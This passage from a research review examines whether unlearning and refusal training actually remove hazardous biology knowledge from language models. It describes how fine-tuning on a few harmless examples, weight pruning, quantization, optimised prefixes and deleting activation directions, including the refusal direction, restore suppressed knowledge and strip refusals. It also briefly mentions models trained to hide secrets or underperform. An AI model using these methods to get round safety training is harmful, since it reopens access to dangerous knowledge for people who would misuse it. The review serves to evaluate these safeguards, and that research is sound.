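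In the first of two further experiments testing the method itself, Deeb and Roger invented names, gave each a random year of birth, and retrained a model that had never seen any of them. Its highest accuracy on V was 31.2%. That is above the 25% expected from guessing, but they normally picked the best result from six learning rates and six lengths of training, and the best of 36 sets of guesses on a few hundred questions would score about 30%.

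In the second, they made a model that certainly still held the facts. They taught it the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers until it scored 98%, then froze those layers and applied unlearning to the second half. They also had the model retain other people's birthdays so that it could not just suppress birthdays in general, which would have been easier to undo. Accuracy on the birthdays it was meant to forget fell to 35%, and retraining on T brought it back to 83%. The method can therefore find knowledge that a model hides fact by fact, at least in this artificial case.

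### Facts that a model learned late

The result was different when Deeb and Roger added the invented birthdays by ordinary fine-tuning and then tried to remove them. Most were still recoverable after RMU. But after gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining brought the model to less than 35% of the original model's accuracy. Guessing would have reached about 25% if the original model knew almost every birthday, so retraining had recovered very little. The same procedure did recover birthdays from the model that hid them in its second half, so these two methods plausibly did remove most of the birthdays.

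In an earlier version of this experiment, retraining did recover the information, but some names in the dataset appeared twice with different birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, the researchers replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared.

The difference matters because TOFU and several other unlearning benchmarks rely on facts that a model learns just before the test. Invented facts are useful because researchers know exactly where the model learned them. But if late additions are easier to erase than facts from pretraining, a method can succeed on TOFU and still fail to remove knowledge of virology. Fan and colleagues chose WMDP over such benchmarks because they found that the initial fine-tuning on TOFU, or on the similar benchmark MUSE, already damages a model's ability to follow instructions.

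Late additions are not always easy to erase, though. Yoon and colleagues, whose work on sentence templates also used TOFU, made a Llama 2 model forget ten invented authors and then trained it further on one of two sets of questions. The first set was about the same authors but never asked for their names. The second asked for the names of different authors in the usual format. After 50 steps of unlearning by gradient ascent, training on the first set never brought back a forgotten name, while a few updates on the second set did. A tester who used only the first set would have concluded that the names were gone.

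Fan and colleagues found another case without any further training. They stored the weights of unlearned models at lower precision, a common way to save memory. This adds no new data, so it can't teach the model anything. On MUSE, where the model had first learned the contents of some books, an NPO model's score for knowledge of the forgotten text rose from 2.1 to 30.3 when they used four bits per weight. The unlearning had probably changed many weights so little that rounding cancelled the change. The same compression left an NPO model's WMDP score unchanged at 28%.

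### Training on something else

A tester can also fine-tune on data outside the forget set. Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned their three protected versions of Zephyr, which had all scored below 30% on WMDP biology, on general biology from the retain set. Ten examples raised the RMU model's score to 61.6%, the DPO refusal-trained model's to 57.0%, and the NPO model's to 52.7%. The original model scored 64.4%, so the recovery fractions were 92%, 80% and 66%. MMLU scores fell by less than two points. A thousand examples fully restored the lost biology accuracy in all three models.

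After fine-tuning on ten passages about other parts of biology, each at most 1,024 tokens long, the RMU model gained almost 32 points, answering about 400 more questions correctly. The passages could hardly have taught it 400 answers about hazardous subjects. Five examples from the forget set itself had a similar effect on RMU and DPO, raising them to 62.4% and 57.3%, but raised NPO only to 47.4%.

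Fine-tuning on data even less related to the subject can also recover suppressed knowledge. In a 2026 experiment, a researcher fine-tuned several unlearned versions of the chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model scored 73.2% on WMDP biology. The table includes a version trained to say "I don't know" to hazardous questions while answering others normally.

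| Unlearning method | WMDP biology before and after mathematics | MMLU before and after mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% → 69.5% | 62.5% → 59.2% |
| NPO | 26.8% → 49.3% | 54.6% → 52.8% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% → 54.1% | 24.9% → 54.7% |
| "I don't know" training | 35.2% → 40.4% | 47.3% → 41.1% |

The RMU model regained 92% of what it had lost on biology while doing slightly worse on everything else, so a general improvement can't explain the recovery. The gradient difference result is harder to interpret, because that model had been guessing on MMLU as well as on WMDP, and the mathematics training raised both scores by nearly 30 points. School mathematics contains no virology, so much of the biology must have come from the weights. But some of the gain may reflect a better ability to work through four options, and the low score before training was evidence of a broken model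 rather than of selective forgetting. The NPO result also needs caution, because that model produced incoherent text whatever the question.

Fine-tuning on arithmetic can restore erased knowledge of biology. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) tests two explanations for this kind of recovery in networks where the knowledge to be erased is a single clause. Fine-tuning on unrelated clauses might move the weights in a roughly random direction that happens to make the erased clause recognisable again. Or it might reverse the erasure, because clauses share parts of the network and restoring one helps to restore another. The researchers compared the direction in which fine-tuning moved the weights with the direction of the original erasure. In every scenario they tried, almost all of the movement lay along the same line as the erasure, which supports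 the second explanation. Large language models may not behave the same way.

Researchers disagree about how much the topic of the fine-tuning data matters. An earlier benchmark, BLUR, reported that fine-tuning on text closer to the forgotten topic restored more of the lost knowledge. Yoon and colleagues noticed that BLUR's on-topic datasets were also larger, so the models trained on them received more updates. When they trained on every dataset for the same number of steps and compared the best result from each run, most of the advantage disappeared. For a model unlearned on Harry Potter, meaningless Latin filler restored about as much knowledge as text about the books.

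The ranking of unlearning methods is also unsettled. Fan and colleagues tested twelve methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and, scoring multiple-choice answers, found that RMU resisted unrelated fine-tuning better than NPO. NPO resisted it better in Łucki and colleagues' tests and in the mathematics experiment. The teams used different checkpoints and training settings, and either could explain the disagreement.

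### Prompts and fine-tuning on the same checkpoint

Three teams tested the public RMU version of Zephyr, so prompts and fine-tuning can be compared on identical weights. The table gives accuracy on WMDP biology. Each recovery fraction uses the same team's scores for the original and unlearned models. The last row comes from a different checkpoint.

| Intervention | Study | Accuracy | Recovery fraction |
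|---|---|---|---|
| None | Łucki and colleagues | 29.9% | – |
| None | Jang and colleagues | 30.7% | – |
| None | Diamant and colleagues | 31.7% | – |
| Best of 18 rewordings, translations and filler texts | Jang and colleagues | 34.2% | 10% |
| Best of three sets of worked examples | Diamant and colleagues | 28.6% | none |
| Better of two scripted conversations | Diamant and colleagues | 30.9% | none |
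| Optimised prefix | Diamant and colleagues | 36.4% | 14% |
| Optimised prefix | Łucki and colleagues | 53.9% | 70% |
| Fine-tuning on ten retain-set examples | Łucki and colleagues | 61.6% | 92% |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples | Łucki and colleagues | 62.4% | 94% |
| *Different checkpoint:* Llama-3-8B-Instruct after RMU, fine-tuned on mathematics | 2026 experiment | 69.5% | 92% |

Jang and colleagues concluded from prompts alone that RMU appears to interfere with coherent output "while successfully removing targeted knowledge". The fine-tuning results contradict this conclusion. They also agree with the results of Deeb and Roger, who recovered most of the lost accuracy by retraining the same checkpoint on held-out facts from WMDP.

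A rough calculation shows how much the prompts missed. If a model either knows an answer or guesses among four options, the share of answers it knows is

$$k = \frac{A - 0.25}{0.75}$$

where $A$ is its accuracy. After training on ten retain-set examples, the RMU model knew about 49% of the answers by this measure, compared with 53% for the original. The best plain prompt revealed only about 12%. A tester who relied on plain prompts would therefore have missed three quarters of the knowledge that a short training run showed to be there. The better of the two optimised prefixes would have missed about a fifth.

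This casts doubt on other conclusions based on prompts. Diamant and colleagues described the erasure in their RMU version of Llama-3-8B as robust, but they did not fine-tune the model. The recovery on mathematics came from a separate RMU checkpoint in the same family, so it doesn't settle what their model contains, but it is a good reason to test their model with fine-tuning.

### Refusals after further training

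Further training can undo refusal training in much the same way. In 2023, Qi and others reported that fine-tuning can undo a model's safety training even when the data is harmless and the user does not intend to weaken it. Łucki and colleagues provide a narrower example, in which they fine-tuned a DPO model on ten harmless biology questions with their answers.

In the 2026 mathematics experiment, the researcher also gave the unlearned models harmful requests of many kinds before any further fine-tuning. The original Llama refused 98% of these requests, but the version trained to say "I don't know" about hazardous biology refused none. Training it to decline more questions on one subject had apparently removed its refusals on others.

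These results are weaker evidence about behaviour than about knowledge. Harmless examples can't teach a model the answers to WMDP, but they can teach it to comply, because each one shows an instruction followed by a helpful answer. A model that stops refusing after such training may have reverted to an older disposition or acquired a new one. Either way, ordinary fine-tuning weakened the refusals, and a company that fine-tunes a chat model for customer service could do the same without noticing.

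Jain and others proposed in 2024 that fine-tuning usually leaves the abilities from pretraining in place and adds a thin "wrapper", a small change that affects when the model uses them. This explanation covers both refusals and unlearning. If it is right, a little further training could remove the wrapper, and so could deleting the few weights that implement it. Deeb and Roger cite this work to explain why the invented birthdays were easier to erase. Facts added by fine-tuning may be part of the wrapper, so removing it would remove them too.

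In each of their three models, Łucki and colleagues looked for weights that mattered on the forget set but not for general ability, and set them to zero. Removing 0.9% of the RMU model's weights raised its score on WMDP biology to 54.0%. Removing 2.4% raised the DPO model to 50.4%, and removing 2.0% raised the NPO model to 40.4%. Deleting weights can't add facts about biology, so the gains must come from knowledge already in the remaining weights. Recovery was incomplete, and smallest for NPO, with a recovery fraction of 31%. Either the wrapper in that model is harder to separate from the rest, or the training damaged some of the underlying knowledge.

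### Testing a version that doesn't refuse

If safety training teaches a model to refuse but leaves its abilities intact, a developer who wants to know what people could misuse the model to do shouldn't test it with the refusals in place. A refusal looks like inability, and a jailbreak may lower the quality of the answer. Some developers therefore test "helpful-only" versions of their models, which they train to follow instructions but not to refuse. Testers can ask these versions dangerous questions directly and score the answers as on any other test.

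A helpful-only version avoids the problem of reteaching if the developer makes it by leaving out refusal training, instead of adding examples of dangerous answers. But it reveals only what refusals were hiding. A model that underperforms for some other reason, as the password-locked models did, would still underperform. The developer would have to train it on the task itself, and then work out how much of the gain was new learning. The helpful-only version also has different weights from the version trained to refuse, so a high score indicates what the model could do if its refusals failed, but not how hard it is to make them fail.

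### When a model resists fine-tuning

So far, fine-tuning has mostly recovered knowledge that prompts could not. When fine-tuning fails too, the knowledge may be gone, or the developer may have made the model harder to train.

Several methods aim to make models resist such fine-tuning. RepNoise adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text so that later training has less to build on. Deeb and Roger retrained a RepNoise model supplied by the method's developers, searching a wide range of learning rates and training lengths. With the right settings, it reached the same accuracy as the original model after fine-tuning.

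Che and colleagues describe TAR (tampering attack resistance) as a way to protect open models from fine-tuning attacks, which it simulates during training. Prompts do little against it. Jang and colleagues found that their best prompt raised one TAR version of Llama 3 from 27.8% to 31.0% on WMDP biology. But Deeb and Roger note that TAR's developers found it vulnerable to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

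Fan and colleagues found that TAR and most other methods designed for robustness did make models more resistant to fine-tuning, but they trained every model with the same learning rate and number of steps. That makes the comparison fair, but it could overstate a model's resistance, as the RepNoise case shows, because an attacker can try other settings. Their test on hazardous biology also used the forget set itself, so some of the recovery there may have been new learning.

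*DETER* (2026) gives the clearest evidence that resistance to prompting differs from absence of knowledge. It trained models of up to a billion weights from scratch, with medicine standing in for a dangerous subject. Some models never saw the medical documents that a filter had caught. Others had the same filtering and also received training, at intervals throughout pretraining, that suppressed medical knowledge. *DETER* then measured how many tokens of medical papers each model had to be fine-tuned on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

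The models with suppression needed substantially more fine-tuning tokens than the models with filtering alone. Missing knowledge can't explain all of this resistance, since the filtered models also lacked most of the material and learned it faster. The suppression must have made the subject harder to learn. That is useful to a developer who releases a model's weights, and *DETER* presents it as a defence. But a tester who measured forgetting by the number of tokens needed would conclude that the suppressed models had forgotten more than models that had seen little of the subject.

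Retraining a model on some of the facts (T) and testing it on the others (V) allows a partial check. If the model learns T, which shows that training works, but still fails on V, the failure counts as evidence that V is gone. If it can't learn T, the test shows nothing about V. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that a model that passes this check may still store each fact in a different part of the network, so that uncovering some facts would not uncover the others. Their approach also requires facts that a tester can split cleanly. A skill such as programming can't be divided into two halves so that practising one doesn't help with the other.

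### What matters to someone who has only prompts

Many of the most capable models are available only through a company's service, and their users can't change the weights. If fine-tuning recovers knowledge that no prompt can, those users can't recover it. A developer of such a model could reasonably measure its resistance to prompts and regard the fine-tuning results as a fact about the weights with no practical consequence.

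It is hard to know that no prompt can recover a piece of suppressed knowledge. On the Zephyr checkpoint, one team's optimised prefix recovered far more than any other prompt. Fine-tuning the model first would have shown that the other prompts had missed a lot. A high score after fine-tuning is therefore a sign that better prompts may exist, although prompts may not be able to recover everything that fine-tuning reveals.

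Fan and colleagues found some statistical support for this use of fine-tuning. Across their twelve methods, resistance to optimised prompts correlated with resistance to training on the forget set, and less strongly with resistance to training on unrelated tasks. They suggest that the stronger correlation arises because optimised prompts and forget-set training both use material from the forgotten subject to look for the worst case. The pattern is at most a rough guide, since it comes from only twelve methods on one model. Training on the forget set, the better predictor of whether prompts will succeed, is also the kind of fine-tuning most likely to teach the model the material again.

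The objection also depends on the weights staying private. When a developer publishes them, anyone with modest equipment can briefly fine-tune the model on ten harmless documents, which is considerably easier than searching for an optimised prefix.

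## Reading and editing the model's internal activations

After fine-tuning, it can be unclear whether a model had retained a fact or relearned it. A tester with access to the weights can avoid this problem by examining the model's activations without training it further. Zephyr-7B computes 4,096 activations per token at every layer. Linear probes and the logit lens only read these numbers, while ablation edits them as the model runs.

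### Probes, the logit lens and ablation

A linear probe is a small classifier that uses weighted sums of the activations to predict something, such as the right letter for a multiple-choice question. The tester fits it on some questions and scores it on others. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes a probe's accuracy as a proxy for how accessible the information is, and cites work in which probes found the correct answer when the model had given a wrong one. If a probe is accurate on new questions, the activations contain information about the answers, and the weights do too unless the questions themselves give the answers away. Poor accuracy means only that the probe found no usable signal at that layer and token.

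The logit lens reads a model's next-word predictions before it has finished computing them. Normally, the model multiplies the activations from its last layer by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to an earlier layer:

$$z_\ell = W_U h_\ell$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activations at layer $\ell$, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and $z_\ell$ is the resulting scores for each token. If "1666" scores highest at a middle layer but the model's answer denies any knowledge of a fire, the model computed the date and later layers suppressed it. Failing to find "1666" is weaker evidence that the model lacks the date, because training doesn't normally prepare the middle layers to be read this way. *LLM Microscope* (2025) describes the tuned lens, which addresses this by learning a correction for each layer.

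Ablation deletes one direction from the activations. A direction is a fixed pattern across the 4,096 numbers, and the edit subtracts however much of that pattern is present:

$$h' = h - (\hat{r} \cdot h)\,\hat{r}$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the direction, scaled to length one. With only two numbers, deleting the direction (1, 0) from the activations (3, 4) leaves (0, 4). To find a direction, researchers usually average the activations in two conditions, such as harmful and harmless prompts, and take the difference. If correct answers return after the deletion, the weights must have held them, since removing the same pattern from every question can hardly supply hundreds of different answers. If they don't return, the tester may have deleted the wrong direction, or the suppression may not depend on a single one.

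### Readings from unlearned models

Łucki and colleagues used the logit lens and ablation on their three protected versions of Zephyr. For the logit lens, they compared the scores of the letters A, B, C and D at each layer. For ablation, they deleted a separate direction at each layer, which they found by comparing the original and protected models on hazardous questions.

| Measurement | Original | RMU | NPO | DPO refusal training |
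|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, ordinary output | 64.4% | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| WMDP biology, logit lens at best layer | 66.2% | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| WMDP biology, directions deleted | – | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| MMLU, before and after deletion | – | 57.1%, 57.3% | 52.1%, 45.6% | 49.7%, 46.7% |

In the original model, the answers became readable at layer 19 of 32. The DPO model's middle layers still favoured many correct answers that its output did not, as one would expect if refusal training mainly changes the last steps. This effect was weaker in the NPO model and almost absent in the RMU model, given that choosing the best of 32 layers could add about two points by chance.

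Probes that Jang and colleagues trained at different layers of the RMU model also detected no meaningful information about the answers. In the ELM model, the Hindi filler text that raised the score to 57% also made the answers readable by a probe, so the filler changed the model's internal computation as well as the letter it printed.

### Knowledge that isn't active

Deeb and Roger object that probes can recover information from the activations but aren't powerful enough to detect everything in the weights. A model may have the date of the Great Fire in its weights, but answering a question about penguins doesn't require computing that date. If unlearning stops a model from retrieving an answer, the answer may also be missing from the activations, even when the question is about the relevant subject.

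This happened with RMU. Probes and the logit lens found almost nothing, but deleting the directions brought the same model to 64.7%. A tester who relied on the readings would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that after unlearning at certain layers, recall through the logit lens fell to 1.5% in English and 1.2% in Hindi, and takes this as confirmation that the knowledge is gone from the model's internal representations. That may be true of the representations it examined, but the RMU result shows why the weights may still contain the knowledge.

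The same limitation affected the models trained to keep secrets. Cywiński and colleagues gave their small guessing model readings from the logit lens and from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that split activations into features people can often interpret. Readings taken while the secret-keeping models handled ordinary requests usually helped the guesser. The same readings from the original models generally did not, so the signal came from the secret. The exception was the encoded instruction, which the original model could partly decode.

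When the researchers asked about the secrets directly, the readings still helped with the user's gender and the encoded instruction, though much less than prefill did, and were of little use for the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without accessing the secret internally, so the secret was often absent from the activations. A tester may therefore learn more from the activations by giving the model a task that requires the secret than by asking for it.

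Artificial secrets can also make these methods look better than they are. In an earlier draft, the researchers trained the secret-word and gender models without unrelated conversations, which biased the activations towards the secret and made readings from the secret-word model unrealistically successful. For the final version, they added ten unrelated examples for every example about the secret.

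### Deleting RMU's noise

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, had earlier examined the same public RMU checkpoint. On hazardous prompts, its activations matched the original model's until layer 8, where they suddenly grew much larger. The increase was RMU's noise, a fixed pattern that Arditi and Chughtai call "junk".

They estimated one such direction for biology and one for cybersecurity, and deleted both throughout the network. This recovered about 71% of the lost accuracy on biology and 45% on cybersecurity. It also made the model coherent again, but not always correct. When they asked for a mutation that makes influenza resistant to a certain drug, the original model named one and the RMU model produced gibberish. After the deletion, the RMU model replied fluently that no such mutation was known.

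Arditi and Chughtai suggested that RMU has a shallow part, the noise, and a deeper part that remains after the noise is deleted. They thought the deeper part might come from neurons that RMU had repurposed to produce noise, but their preliminary tests of this were inconclusive. Łucki and colleagues later recovered all the accuracy lost on the biology benchmark by deleting a different direction at each layer, so the apparently deeper part was also suppression, at least on that benchmark.

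Their partial results on NPO and DPO call for similar caution. Ablation recovered 45% of the lost accuracy in the NPO model and 62% in the DPO model, and lowered both models' MMLU scores. Łucki and colleagues interpreted NPO's greater resistance as a sign of deep unlearning, but ablation probably missed knowledge that was still there, because fine-tuning on a thousand harmless examples had fully restored both models' biology scores.

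### Is unlearning refusal under another name?

The idea of deleting directions came from research on refusals. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared chat models' activations on harmful and harmless instructions and used the difference as a "refusal direction". Deleting this direction largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If unlearning worked through the same mechanism, deleting the refusal direction should also bring back the unlearned answers.

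In the 2026 experiment that fine-tuned models on school mathematics, the researcher tested this on six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The test makes sense only if the model refuses harmful requests and deleting the direction stops the refusals. Only one, trained with a variant of RMU, met both conditions. Its refusal rate fell from 98% to zero, but its WMDP biology score didn't improve, and the 95% confidence interval excluded a gain of more than 1.4 points. Of the others, one rarely refused even before the deletion, and several produced text too incoherent to judge.

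The researcher then deleted directions that separated the unlearned models from the original on the forget set. This raised the RMU variant's score from 34.3% to 57.9% (a recovery fraction of 61%) and ordinary RMU's from 28.0% to 53.9% (57%). MMLU scores stayed about the same, and deleting random directions produced no significant recovery. Both models' explanations often failed to support their newly correct answers, so the scores may overstate how much usable knowledge came back. Still, the RMU variant's low score evidently depended on something other than its refusal direction.

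The null result for the refusal direction is less surprising given the findings of Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*. They gave two ordinary chat models WMDP questions with and without the answer options. The models almost always chose a letter when they had options, even for questions they usually refused without them. In Llama-3.1-8B, the activations for these questions had a similarity of about 0.11 to the refusal direction without options and 0.04 with them, compared with 0.03 for harmless prompts. Deleting the direction had almost no effect on the choice of letter.

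Deleting the refusal direction could therefore raise a multiple-choice score very little. The experiment rules out the refusal direction as the main cause of the RMU variant's low score, but it doesn't show whether refusals also hinder answers to open questions. The DPO model of Łucki and colleagues did lose accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but its training had penalised the correct options.

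Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, and some components remain after ablation. If other directions could also cause refusal, failing to recover knowledge by deleting one direction is weaker evidence that the model lacks it. According to a summary in *Minionese* (2026), other researchers have separated a model's representation of harmfulness from its tendency to refuse, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak has made it comply.

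RMU works differently from refusal training but has the same weakness, because both leave most of the knowledge in the weights. Refusal training changes which reply the model gives, while RMU disrupts the computation that would produce the answer. One of the researchers behind the WMDP benchmark, replying to Arditi and Chughtai, wondered whether RMU should count as unlearning or as robust refusal. Other methods may hide knowledge in other ways. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* reports that deleting a single direction completely restored forget-set accuracy after unlearning with a method called LUNAR.

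### Toxic language after DPO

Preference training can leave unwanted behaviour in the weights too. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe to recognise toxic comments from the activations of GPT-2 medium, an early model with 355 million weights. They used the probe to find sets of weights that, when active, make insults and swear words more likely. Training the model with DPO on about 24,600 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations then lowered its average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208.

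The training hardly changed the toxic weights. It made many tiny adjustments across the network that shifted the activations so that they triggered the toxic weights less often. Lee and colleagues reversed the effect by making seven of the toxic weights ten times easier to trigger. Toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the quality of the text did not suffer. This recovery required editing weights, not just prompting, but the edit was too small to have taught the model to swear.

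*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee co-wrote, corrected part of this explanation. In the original versions of four models, the researchers set only the toxic neurons to their activity levels after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the reduction in toxicity. Most of the reduction came from small shifts in many other neurons, some of which promoted harmless language. But DPO again barely changed the weights, so the finding that it leaves the toxic features in place still stands.

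### The geometry of known and unknown subjects

Probes and ablation need known answers or a second model for comparison. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, propose a measure that needs neither. They take a question about Harry Potter, replace the identifying names to make it anonymous, and subtract one set of activations from the other:

$$\Delta v_i = h(q_i) - h(a_i)$$

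Here $q_i$ is the question and $a_i$ its anonymous version. The subtraction should cancel the grammar and leave whatever the model associates with the subject. If the model knows the subject, they expect the differences from many questions to point in similar directions, and if it doesn't, they expect them to scatter. They call this scatter activation fragmentation. One version of the measure averages the differences in batches and then takes the mean squared distance between the batches' directions:

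$$D = 2 - 2\bar{c}$$

where $\bar{c}$ is the average cosine similarity. The distance is 0 if all the directions agree and 2 if they are at right angles.

In all ten chat models tested, from three families, TOFU's invented authors produced more scatter than Harry Potter, by an average of 1.2 on this scale. One weakness of the comparison is that the Harry Potter questions concern one fictional world, while TOFU's concern unrelated authors, whose differences might point in different directions even if a model knew them all. Peleg and colleagues repeated the test with Star Wars, but that is also a single world. Questions about several real, well-known authors would be a fairer comparison. The researchers also acknowledge that replacing names can introduce artefacts from the way models split words into tokens.

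They then tested whether scatter predicts how easily knowledge comes back after unlearning. They applied five unlearning methods to three models and three subjects, then attacked the resulting models in several ways. One measure of scatter had a rank correlation of −0.51 with recovery by in-context examples, so more scatter went with less recovery. But other measures correlated at +0.45 with recovery by optimised prompts and +0.48 with recovery by edited activations. Measures of scatter could therefore suggest that a model is safer against one attack and more vulnerable to another.

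A correlation of 0.51 also accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in ranks. In-context examples recovered almost nothing from any of the models, which means that result concerns small differences between attacks that barely worked. At individual layers, correlations reached −0.85 and −0.89, but these were the strongest of many combinations of layers and measures, and they came from only 11 and 15 runs.

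Fragmentation can't replace a prompt search, because it describes a whole subject and can't show whether a model retains a particular fact. A successful prompt produces an answer the tester can check. But fragmentation takes little compute, since it needs only two runs per question and no generated text, and it can show where to search harder. After gradient ascent, one Llama 3 model's answers no longer overlapped with the correct ones at all, but the scatter in its activations was almost the same as before unlearning.

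## Models that never learned the material

Very few models can serve as the control mentioned earlier, a model that never had the knowledge. Those that exist don't always behave the way researchers assumed such a model would.

### Retraining as the reference standard

The usual reference standard for unlearning, as explained earlier, is a model retrained without the forget set. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, express an unlearned model's distance from this standard as the average difference between the two models' predictions:

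$$d(\theta_u, \theta_r) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left\lVert \text{Pred}(\theta_u, x_i) - \text{Pred}(\theta_r, x_i)\right\rVert^2$$

Here $\theta_u$ and $\theta_r$ are the weights of the unlearned and retrained models, and the $x_i$ are $m$ test inputs. Unlearning succeeds if the distance is below some small tolerance.

Testers can rarely calculate this distance, because each new forget set requires another full training run. Training a model with 7 billion weights on 550 billion tokens can take 128 specialised chips about five days, and Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens.

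The standard also doesn't account for the order of training. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets in four different orders, then applied identical unlearning to the dataset that taught refusals. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent lowered the average log probability of refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them first, but by only 2.9 if it had learned them last. Models that differ this much can't all match one retrained model. The result applies only to methods that use just the forget set, so it doesn't cover RMU or gradient difference.

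*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) provides a true reference for small additions to the training data. The researchers pretrained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights in pairs, one on ordinary English text and the other on the same text plus book passages, biographies and test questions. The additions made up at most 0.08% of the training data. They randomly chose how often each item appeared, from never to 256 times, so a tester can also compare biographies that a single model has seen with ones it hasn't. Models could forget items that appeared only early in training, so a model may not retain a text it has seen.

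### Filtering hazardous biology out of pretraining

The closest large-scale example involving dangerous knowledge is *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. Their strong filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of 6,178, mostly technical terms from virology and related fields. This removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a final phase with more scientific text. A weaker version used a classifier in the final phase to restore documents that the list had flagged unnecessarily.

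WMDP turned out to be a poor test of whether a model lacks knowledge. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the biology questions, and three larger models all answered the same 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly from the options alone. O'Brien and colleagues therefore also scored the models on the other 868 questions, and on a version of the test that compares the probability of each answer without listing the options.

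| Model | All WMDP biology questions | Without the 405 guessable questions | Without listed options | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weaker filter | 41.2% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models had seen little or none of the hazardous material. They scored about 25% when the options weren't listed, as expected from guessing, but about 40% on the full multiple-choice test. Further training on almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of both the filtered and unfiltered models by only about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap between them.

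A score of 25% is therefore too low a floor for many of the recoveries in earlier sections. The strongly filtered model kept 54% of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. If the same were true of Zephyr, which scored 64.4%, a version that had never learned the hazardous material would score about

$$25 + 0.54 \times (64.4 - 25) \approx 46\%$$

This is only a rough guide, because Zephyr is a different and more capable model. But it suggests that when an optimised prefix raises an unlearned Zephyr's score from 30% to 46%, it may have restored general biology knowledge and test-taking skill rather than hazardous knowledge. Recoveries to 57% or 62% are harder to explain this way.

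Prompting revealed little in the filtered models when questions had no answer options. O'Brien and colleagues tried prompts with 16 worked examples and prompts optimised by automated search. They compared the filtered models with unfiltered ones protected by circuit breaking, which scrambles activations on hazardous text. On average, filtering resisted the optimised prompts better than circuit breaking did, but resisted worked examples less well. A filtered model can still use shortcuts in a multiple-choice test, so a circuit-broken model may score lower without knowing less.

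In two other experiments, the filtered models made gains that a tester could mistake for recovered knowledge. Perturbing their activations, with settings tuned on 32 other questions, was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not on questions without answer options. Training them on hazardous-biology papers that a language model had rewritten to be false also often raised scores, although false papers can't teach correct answers. The researchers suspect that both interventions helped the models exploit shortcuts.

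O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did much better when the prompt included the relevant abstract, and answered the questions well. Filtering therefore doesn't prevent the in-context reteaching described earlier. Circuit-broken models did badly even with the abstract in the prompt. This suggests suppression, because a model that merely lacks a fact should still be able to use it when the prompt supplies it.

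### Relearning after filtering and after unlearning

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as the circuit-broken ones. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. The difference was clearest when the researchers fine-tuned on Wikipedia text instead. This quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't change the filtered models' scores on hazardous biology.

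Later work with smaller models found a narrower gap. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. They compared removing whole documents with removing only the medical tokens. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. With document removal, the fraction was about 1/30.

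They also applied RMU and measured how much medical text each model needed during fine-tuning to match the unfiltered one. The RMU model needed 13 times fewer tokens than the one trained with token removal, but only 1.5 times fewer than the one trained with document filtering. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model was much worse at predicting medical text than any of the filtered models, but it improved sharply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually.

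*DETER* found that even a filtered model with 1 billion weights needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. O'Brien's models withstood training on thousands of times more text, but they were tested on specific facts. Predicting a medical paper probably depends in large part on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up without learning many facts. In *DETER*, adding RMU to the filtered model raised the requirement to 150,000 tokens, and adding suppression throughout pretraining raised it to 2.09 million.

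Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, changed the relearning speed of O'Brien's own models without changing what they knew. A language model decides which earlier tokens to attend to by multiplying lists of numbers called queries and keys. Scaling the queries up by a factor $\alpha$ and the keys down by the same factor leaves the product unchanged:

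$$(\alpha q) \cdot \left(\frac{k}{\alpha}\right) = q \cdot k$$

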